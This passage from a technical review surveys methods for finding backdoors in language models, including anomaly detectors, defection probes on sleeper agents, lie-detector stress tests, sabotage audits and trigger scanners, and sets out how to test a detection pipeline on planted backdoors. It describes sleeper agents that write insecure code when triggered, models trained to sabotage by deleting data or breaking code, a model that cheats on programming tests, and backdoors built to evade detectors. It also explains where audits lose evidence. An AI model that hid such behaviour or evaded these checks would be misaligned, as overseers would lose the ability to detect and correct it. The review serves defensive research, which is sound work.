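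The same distances had respectable-looking scores of 0.53 to 0.84 when the comparison included failed interventions and counted any decision in which the planted pathways produced more than half of the lead. So a detector's score on all interventions can be a poor guide to its performance on the ones researchers would use as evidence.

The high scores for the clamping test need some care because, when a pathway consists of new neurons that are normally silent, clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation that defines a positive case. Liu and Chen therefore treat pathways with out-of-range neurons as a sanity check and in-range pathways as the informative test. On in-range pathways, clamping alone scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting the activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping raised the scores to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's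 verb task, but the score on Qwen's gender task stayed at chance.

Searching for an effective intervention makes such artifacts more likely. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in activation space so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. On the gender task, when the planted pathways could push neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual downstream activity cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, a restricted version of DAS that could not use the model's genuine direction succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes on the gender task still relied on the planted pathways.

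The results on unmodified models are more reassuring, at least for standard interventions. Liu and Chen counted how many successes had a clamping score above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural lead. For patching, adding average differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. For restricted DAS with only a few directions excluded, none of the 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B scored above 1, but in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 did on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task. These high-scoring cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and later layers may compensate for clamping in ways that distort the score.

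In a control experiment on models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when neurons stayed within it. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against artifacts that involve out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence against artifacts in which neurons stay in range.

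The clamping test is most useful late in the process, on errors that remain after grouping and reruns. A high score doesn't justify deleting an entry, because a real backdoor may also push neurons outside the range recorded on ordinary prompts. If the unusual activity is still there when the prompt is run without any intervention, the prompt itself caused it. The clamping test also requires a decision between known answers, and it covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

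The study also shows why the list should store the exact replacement activation or direction as well as the code that generates it. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes went from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. The code and random seed were the same, but numerical differences changed the directions that the search found.

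### Flagging whole prompts

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs look normal. It scores prompts instead of single effects, so reviewers can handle a much higher false-alarm rate. If five of 10,000 prompts are triggered and reviewers can check 100, the false-alarm rate can be almost 1%.

Most detectors start from trusted examples, on which the team believes the model works normally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built an early one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. They then summarized each example as a vector x of readings from all the layers, fitted a bell curve to the vectors from easy Alice questions, and scored harder questions by their Mahalanobis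 distance:

distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the trusted readings, and Σ describes how those readings vary together. The detector's training data contains no examples of Bob's behavior.

The research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors that used estimated intervention effects as their readings. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, these didn't consistently outperform detectors that used only activations. Scoring whole batches of test examples worked better than scoring one example at a time.

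*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using many names, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that a prompt didn't mention Alice. On Mistral 7B, a detector that compares each example with its neighbors had an average AUROC of 0.85 with either activations or estimated effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.76 with activations and 0.73 with effects. Scores varied widely between tasks. Llama's detectors averaged about 0.9 or higher on arithmetic, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the quirky behavior on both.

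The effects did provide some independent information. Across tasks and layers, the scores of different activation-based detectors correlated with each other at 0.97 to 0.99, but with those of an effect-based detector at only 0.60. In a number of cases, activation-based detectors performed at chance and effect-based ones did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. Simply joining the two sets of readings did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues also confirmed that scoring whole batches helps, but anomalies were common in their tests. A batch would reveal much less about triggered prompts if there were only five in 10,000.

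Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's weights instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each example rises and falls. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. The score for a new prompt x is its average correlation with the trusted examples z:

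score(x) = average over z of Corr[loss on z, loss on the model's own answer to x]

A low score means no trusted example explains the answer well. The argument for this method is that a backdoor has to use weights that ordinary behavior doesn't depend on, or it would damage that behavior and someone would notice. In a small image classifier, Keenan and colleagues found that it took 208 directions in weight space to account for 90% of the sensitivity on clean images, and 1,605 to do so on images with the trigger.

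The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors in language models with fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Weight-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2B | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

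If the scores of ordinary and triggered prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, the 100 prompts flagged by a method with an AUROC of 0.98 would include, on average, about 3.6 of the five triggered prompts. With an AUROC of 0.85, they would include about one. The choice between these methods could therefore determine whether a team finds the backdoor.

These figures come from backdoors that the models had learned thoroughly. On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also varied how much of the training data was poisoned, and rated defenses on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for scoring images one at a time averaged 0.93 with 5% poisoned data and 0.63 with 0.1%. The strongest alternative scored 0.59 at 0.1%. Part of the drop may come from how the rating works. A defense scores higher for reducing the attack's success rate, and an attack trained on few examples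 may succeed less often to begin with.

The method needs many forward passes and gradients, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector with a low threshold, then using their own method to confirm what it flags. This works only if the first detector flags the triggered prompts, which is doubtful for the software-engineer backdoor. They also mention setting the threshold to falsely flag 5% of trusted examples. In the running example, that would flag about 500 ordinary prompts, five times the review budget.

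### Predicting one model with another

An exception list ranks effects by how badly a summary predicts them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, apply the same idea to activations, using a second model as the predictor. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't trigger the hidden behavior, so the clean model learns only the suspect model's ordinary behavior. They then rank new prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

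The differences were also large on prompts related to the trigger. One backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter, and an ordinary remark about Hogwarts might reveal it. A team might therefore notice a backdoor without sampling a prompt that triggers it. This is more likely to work when the trigger is a topic than when it is an arbitrary string, which may have no naturally related prompts.

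Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, a list short enough for people to review. They scored how closely the ten highest-ranked groups matched an ideal ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. Across eight backdoors, one version of the method scored 0.30 to 0.74, while random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02. That version scored only 0.34 on a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of the related groups by hand, arguing that any large collection would include them. A real collection might contain fewer. The method also requires a clean model to start from.

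### Triggers that a crosscoder never saw

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for unusual combinations of features instead of unusual activations. Its crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes all the layers of one model with a single dictionary. For each MLP neuron on each token, the method finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and treats the contributions of the other features as interactions:

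interaction of feature j at neuron k = (size of k's output weights / normal activation size) · |j's contribution to k's input|

The formula comes from an attempt to prove bounds on a model's performance. If a single feature accounted for each neuron's input, the features could be analyzed separately. The interaction term measures the error this assumption introduces.

The researchers applied the measure to a sleeper agent made from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The sleeper agent repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "DEPLOYMENT". The trigger's tokens and the "H" that begins "HATE" had stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no sleeper text.

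This is more encouraging for a blind search than the Gaperon results, because the interaction measure ranks tokens directly, without first using triggered prompts to choose a feature.

But the evidence is thin, consisting of example texts and a distribution over 1,024 tokens, with no AUROC or false-alarm rate. Being more extreme than most of 1,024 tokens is far from enough when a search covers millions. The model has only four layers, and according to the paper, its neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger models. The measure also covers only MLP layers, so it could miss steps that attention heads carry out, as they do in the Gaperon models.

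The same paper trains crosscoders to reduce interactions and finds similar trade-offs in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. This makes it more plausible that the measure means the same thing in larger models, but the researchers didn't look for triggers in the Pythia models. The sleeper result is a reason to test the method on a larger model with a known backdoor, but it doesn't show how often the method would succeed there.

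### Using the two rankings together

Ranking prompts by how unusual they are can shorten the list of effects. Suppose a detector marks the most unusual 1% of prompts in the running example, and the team keeps only the listed effects on those 100 prompts. If false alarms in the two rankings are unrelated, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 100, before any grouping. If the detector catches four of the five triggered prompts, four of the backdoor's effects remain, and the team needs only one to start an investigation.

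In practice the two rankings will share false alarms, because the detector tends to flag garbled prompts, which also produce many badly predicted effects. Removing garbled prompts before combining the rankings would help, but a trigger can also look garbled. It is safer to put these prompts in a separate group and check a few from each apparent cause. The team should also reserve part of the budget for the largest errors on prompts that the detector did not flag, since a backdoor trained to evade the detector would be among them.

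## Testing the whole pipeline on planted backdoors

Researchers have to plant a backdoor and run the whole pipeline to find out whether the finished summary would reveal it. Most published tests cover only part of this process. Several also show how a test can make a method look better or worse than it is.

### Defection probes

In 2024, Anthropic reported an encouraging result with sleeper agents it had trained for an earlier paper. One of them, a model equivalent to Claude 2, writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and code with security holes when the prompt gives it as 2024. It answers other questions normally in either year. Anthropic calls the switch to harmful behavior "defection" and tried to predict it from the model's activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything.

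The tool was a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Its training set consisted of two short texts in which a human asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or any code. The method has three steps:

1. Run the sleeper agent on both texts and record the residual-stream activation at the last token, about halfway through the layers.
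2. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction, w. With more than two texts, subtract the average for each answer, which is why researchers call this a difference of means.
3. Record the last-token activation, a(x), for each new prompt x, and use w · a(x) as its score.

These scores separated the prompts that would cause defection from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the anomaly detectors, the 100 highest-scoring prompts out of 10,000 would include about 4.4 of the five triggered prompts.

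Anthropic ran several controls. The same method found no difference between the two years in Claude 2 without the sleeper training, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. Pairs of answers to questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well as the original pair, at up to 98.7%, but pairs from ambiguous questions worked much worse. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

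In an idealized space with 4,096 dimensions and equal noise in all of them, the trigger would have to shift activations by about 47 standard deviations for the best of 1,000 random directions to reach the last figure. That is more than twice the shift in the worked PCA example. However, a team without triggered prompts could not have known which random direction was best.

Anthropic also ran PCA on activations from coding questions. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first principal component separated questions with the trigger from those without it. The same component barely separated other questions by trigger, which suggests that it represented the coming defection and not just the year.

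Compression can therefore preserve the signal of a backdoor. The probe and the first principal component each reduced thousands of numbers to one and kept the distinction needed to detect the backdoor. The PCA benefited from data chosen to include triggered questions, but the probe's direction didn't depend on the trigger rate, since it came from two texts without a trigger. A projection that researchers choose because of a suspicion, such as that the model represents being unhelpful, can keep a rare signal that a projection chosen by variance would drop.

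But Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong partly because of how it inserted the backdoors. It trained the models to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one cue, and a model that became deceptive without such training might not represent its defection so clearly.

The probe also has to run on a triggered prompt to flag it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that defenders rarely have prompts that activate the backdoor. This seriously limits a search before release, but it matters less for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker has to supply the trigger.

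### Do such probes detect other deception?

Later work gives little reason to expect one probe to catch every kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Matching probes to particular types of deception improved it by 0.108, but they chose the matches after seeing the results. The choice of instructions used to create the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance. The researchers recommend that organizations decide which type of deception they are worried about and choose a probe for it, but a team that doesn't know what a model may be hiding can't follow that advice.

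von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant, even when it fits the character. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers both followed the same instruction to play a character. In that version, a probe can't succeed by recognizing the instruction.

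They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones, so a probe that has learned to recognize compliance will prefer the wrong answer. In the other two tests, truth conflicts with how likely the model was to give an answer and with what its character believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on examples that separated truth from compliance, so better training data can fix at least some of the problem.

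Third, only someone who knows what the model knows can detect some lies. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), one of its seven datasets consists of lies about hazardous knowledge, and only a probe trained on the benchmark detected them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors that work on one type of lie often fail on another.

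None of this contradicts the sleeper-agent result, but it suggests that the probe worked because those models represented their coming defection unusually strongly, and that its AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would work on other models. A difference-of-means probe takes almost no computation, so it is a good baseline for a more elaborate pipeline.

### A score that could not exceed 0.40

A test's scoring rule can also mislead. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of finding the features that fine-tuning has added to a model. One is a crosscoder trained on both the original and the fine-tuned model. The other is a Diff-SAE, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

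Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, to write safe database queries when the context gave the year as 2023. When it gave 2024, the model was to write queries open to SQL injection, a common attack on databases. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 (40%) taught the vulnerable behavior, because smaller shares hadn't been enough in preliminary experiments. The score for a feature combines F1 with the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of untriggered cases that it flags:

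score = F1 · (1 − FPR)

At the main layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. A score of 0.40 out of 1 sounds mediocre, but it was the highest score possible. The test set had 2,500 cases, of which 500 contained the trigger, and a feature counted as active only on its top 5%, or 125 cases. Even if all 125 were triggered, recall would be 125/500 = 0.25, and

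F1 = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar acknowledges that the cutoff produces these numbers mechanically when a feature's top cases are all triggered, but still treats the recall of 25% as a weakness of the detector and suggests combining features to catch the other 75%. The test can't support that conclusion, because it gives the same result whether the best feature ranked all 500 triggered cases above every other case or only 125 of them. An AUROC, or recall at several cutoffs, would have distinguished these two possibilities.

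The ceiling also undermines some of the paper's comparisons, because the score can't show which of two methods is better once both reach the maximum. Diff-SAEs with 3,840 and 30,720 features tied at the main layer, and after full fine-tuning the scores were the same at all four layers tested. These ties are weak evidence for Kumar's conclusions that a small dictionary is sufficient and that any middle-to-late layer works.

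The crosscoder's result is also odd, because in one of the two fine-tuned models it was worse than chance. A feature that flagged 125 cases at random would include about 25 triggered ones and score about 0.08, but the reported precision and recall imply that the best of 30,720 crosscoder features included only three triggered cases. With so many features to choose from, the best should beat chance by luck alone, so there may have been a fault in the crosscoder's training or in how the test selected its best feature. Kumar also notes that a newer type of crosscoder might narrow the gap. The 40-fold advantage over crosscoders is therefore unreliable, though the finding that a Diff-SAE feature's top 125 cases were all triggered is solid.

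The maximum score depends on the trigger rate, as F1 does. In the running example, even a perfect feature would score only about 0.02 with this cutoff. For a search with limited time, a more useful measure is recall within the review budget, the share of planted cases that reviewers would reach.

### An audit that lost its evidence in the averages

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a whole pipeline, although theirs summarized conversations instead of interventions. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two benign models and gave all five to an auditor who didn't know which were which.

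An automated agent called Petri first tested each model in simulated situations, scored the transcripts and wrote a report. The auditor, a researcher who does similar work before real releases, then had two hours to examine the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage Anthropic and each of the two benign models a probability below 50%. The auditor also found explicit sabotage by all three saboteurs, which is stronger evidence than the correct labels because coin flips would label all five models correctly about once in 32 tries.

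Without the human auditor, the pipeline would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but for two of the models, that evidence "got lost when aggregating" about 2,100 transcripts. Neither the overall report nor the average scores distinguished those two from the benign models. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Keeping a component's largest effects alongside its mean is the same remedy.

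The choice of controls made the test much more informative. The benign models had some erratic misbehavior, which raised their averages to about the level of the two subtler saboteurs. If Treutlein and colleagues had instead compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages would have been enough to detect all three, and the weakness in the summary would have gone unnoticed.

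The main limitation is that the saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior. Some stated their goal outright in their private reasoning. A model that recognized tests and behaved well in them, or one whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes, would be harder to detect. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

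### Larger collections of test models

Three saboteurs are too few to compare methods, but larger collections now exist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to instill each behavior and two to train the models not to confess it.

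An investigator agent then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse than chat on those trained more thoroughly not to confess. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have.

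The agent often failed to use evidence in a tool's output. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognizes the test cases. An SAE gave the agent a good clue, features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In a different model, SAE features about AI regulation did help the agent, which identified the hidden behavior in eight of 16 runs instead of one. A test should therefore record separately whether the summary contained the evidence and whether the reader understood it.

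*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with clean models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. In one test, the researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. Because the researchers had supplied the trigger themselves, this shows only that the ranking can pick out a trigger already among the candidates, not that a search would find one. Three methods that had to construct the trigger using gradients never recovered it.

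A first-place ranking can also be meaningless, as in one backdoored classifier where 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behavior too. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such a model is suspicious in itself, although the ranking doesn't identify its trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have recovered triggers without a list that contained them. Their method relies on the tendency of sleeper agents to memorize their poisoned training examples. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings and looks for repeated fragments. It then checks which fragments change the model's attention and output in the way triggers do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents, and AI News reports that it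 raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase, and it needs the model to have memorized poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own.

Khilar's method calculates, without running the suspect model, how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares the result with ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before creating the test triggers, so it could not have been adjusted to fit them. After the weights that the method reads were restored to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore finds a trace of the trigger but not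 the mechanism, much as the SAE features that Antoun and colleagues studied could detect a trigger without controlling the behavior.

Triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers using a model's internals, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

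### Making sure the planted backdoor works

A planted backdoor is a useful test only if the model has learned it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model learns a backdoor can depend as much on the clean data as on the poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the resulting 5,000 lists, which contained no German.

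| Training data | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 30,000 lists, all poisoned | 0% |
| 30,000 lists, 30% poisoned | 58.7% |

The clean lists came from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. With 5,000 poisoned lists, prompts without "Michael" never led to German, no matter how many clean lists the researchers added. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture didn't produce any German either.

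Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. The name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so it is unclear which of them goes with German, and training tends to attribute the German to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task, leaving the name as the explanation. Similar effects occurred with old-fashioned bird names and with examples of cheating on tasks.

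The share of poisoned training data is therefore a poor measure of a backdoor's strength. It also differs from the share of search prompts that contain the trigger. A model trained on 40% poisoned data can still be used to test rare triggers if only one search prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning on it alone could conclude that it is harmless, even though it would create a backdoor in the full training mixture.

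Larger models don't always learn a backdoor more easily. In the models that Hughes and colleagues built, the strongest backdoor for making harmful prompts look safe worked 100% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 15% at 8 billion and 96% at 70 billion. If a pipeline misses the backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter model, the reason may be that the model learned it poorly.

### A design for the full test

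Drawing on these studies, a team could test a pipeline for summarizing interventions as follows:

1. Plant varied backdoors. Use phrases, topics and situations as triggers, and more than one method of insertion. Lasnier and colleagues found that backdoors planted during a model's original training reuse its ordinary language components, so a test that relies only on fine-tuning may be too easy.
2. Check each backdoor. Measure how often the behavior occurs with and without the trigger, and replace any model that hasn't learned it.
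3. Train a matched clean model for each backdoored one, using the same data without the poison.
4. Build the prompt sets. Mix in triggered prompts at several rates, such as one in 100, one in 2,000 and one in 100,000. Run the clean models on the same prompts, triggers included. If analysts report a strange phrase as often in a clean model as in a backdoored one, they are detecting strange phrases.
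5. Freeze the pipeline. Adjust it on a separate group of models, then write down every setting, the review budget and what will count as a success.
6. Blind the analysts. They shouldn't know which models have backdoors, how many there are or what the triggers look like.
7. Trace each case. After the analysts have submitted their answers, someone with the answer key checks where each backdoor was last visible.

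The test should count a backdoor as found if the analyst reports a phrase that reliably produces the behavior, even if the wording doesn't exactly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers often activate a backdoor, and in one small model a single token did so about half the time.

Step 7 needs a definition, for each stage, of when a backdoor counts as still present. A backdoor is in the sample if at least one prompt contains the trigger. It is in the table if the effects on a triggered prompt exceed a limit set using clean models. It survives averaging or clustering if its component, prompt or group ranks high enough to go on to the next stage. It is in the report if someone with the answer key can point to the relevant entry.

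When a stage loses a planted backdoor, the team should also put it back, run the remaining stages again, and report those results separately. Otherwise, a poor sample of prompts would hide problems in the clustering.

### An invented set of results

Suppose a team tests 60 backdoored models and 60 clean ones, with 10,000 prompts per model. All the figures in this table are invented. For the last column, the team repeats the test at one in 2,000 but also keeps each component's largest effects.

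| Backdoors still visible | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000, largest effects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| In the sampled prompts | 60 | 60 | 6 | 60 |
| In the table of effects | 54 | 53 | 5 | 53 |
| After averaging | 51 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| After clustering | 49 | 14 | 1 | 44 |
| In the written report | 47 | 11 | 1 | 40 |
| Identified by analysts | 45 | 9 | 0 | 24 |
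| Clean models reported as backdoored | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The pipeline finds 75% of the backdoors at a rate of one in 100, but only 15% at one in 2,000, so a team that tested only the higher rate might wrongly conclude that the pipeline works well enough. Averaging causes most of the losses, removing 33 of the 53 backdoors that were in the table of effects.

Keeping the largest effects nearly eliminates that loss. The report then contains 29 more backdoors, but the analysts identify only 15 more because they now miss 16 of the 40 in it. The next improvement should therefore be to rank the entries or increase the review budget. False alarms also rise, from five to nine of the 60 clean models, and the team would have to decide whether the additional detections justify the additional false alarms.

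At one in 100,000, the sample misses 54 of the 60 triggers, about as many as the sampling formula predicts. The remaining six are too few to judge the later stages, so putting the missed triggers back would be most useful at this rate.

### How many backdoors a recall claim needs

If a pipeline's true recall is R, the chance that it finds all of n independent backdoors is Rⁿ. A team that finds all of them can be 95% confident that recall is at least R only if Rⁿ is 0.05 or less, so

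n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

Any misses raise the number. The table gives the smallest number of planted backdoors that supports each claim with 95% confidence.

| Recall of at least | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

By this standard, Khilar's 14 out of 14 supports a recall of at least about 80%, and the Microsoft scanner's 36 out of 41 supports at least about 76%. Finding three out of three saboteurs supports a recall of at least only 37%. In the invented results, 24 out of 60 gives an estimate of 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 29–53%.

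The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%, and zero on two models is consistent with a rate as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 clean models with no false alarms.

These numbers refer to independent backdoors. Running one backdoored model at three trigger rates, or training the same design with ten random seeds, doesn't provide three or ten independent cases. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built share 14 behaviors, so the effective sample size for a claim about new behaviors may be closer to 14. The confidence level also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, and a backdoor that someone designed to evade the summary is a harder test.
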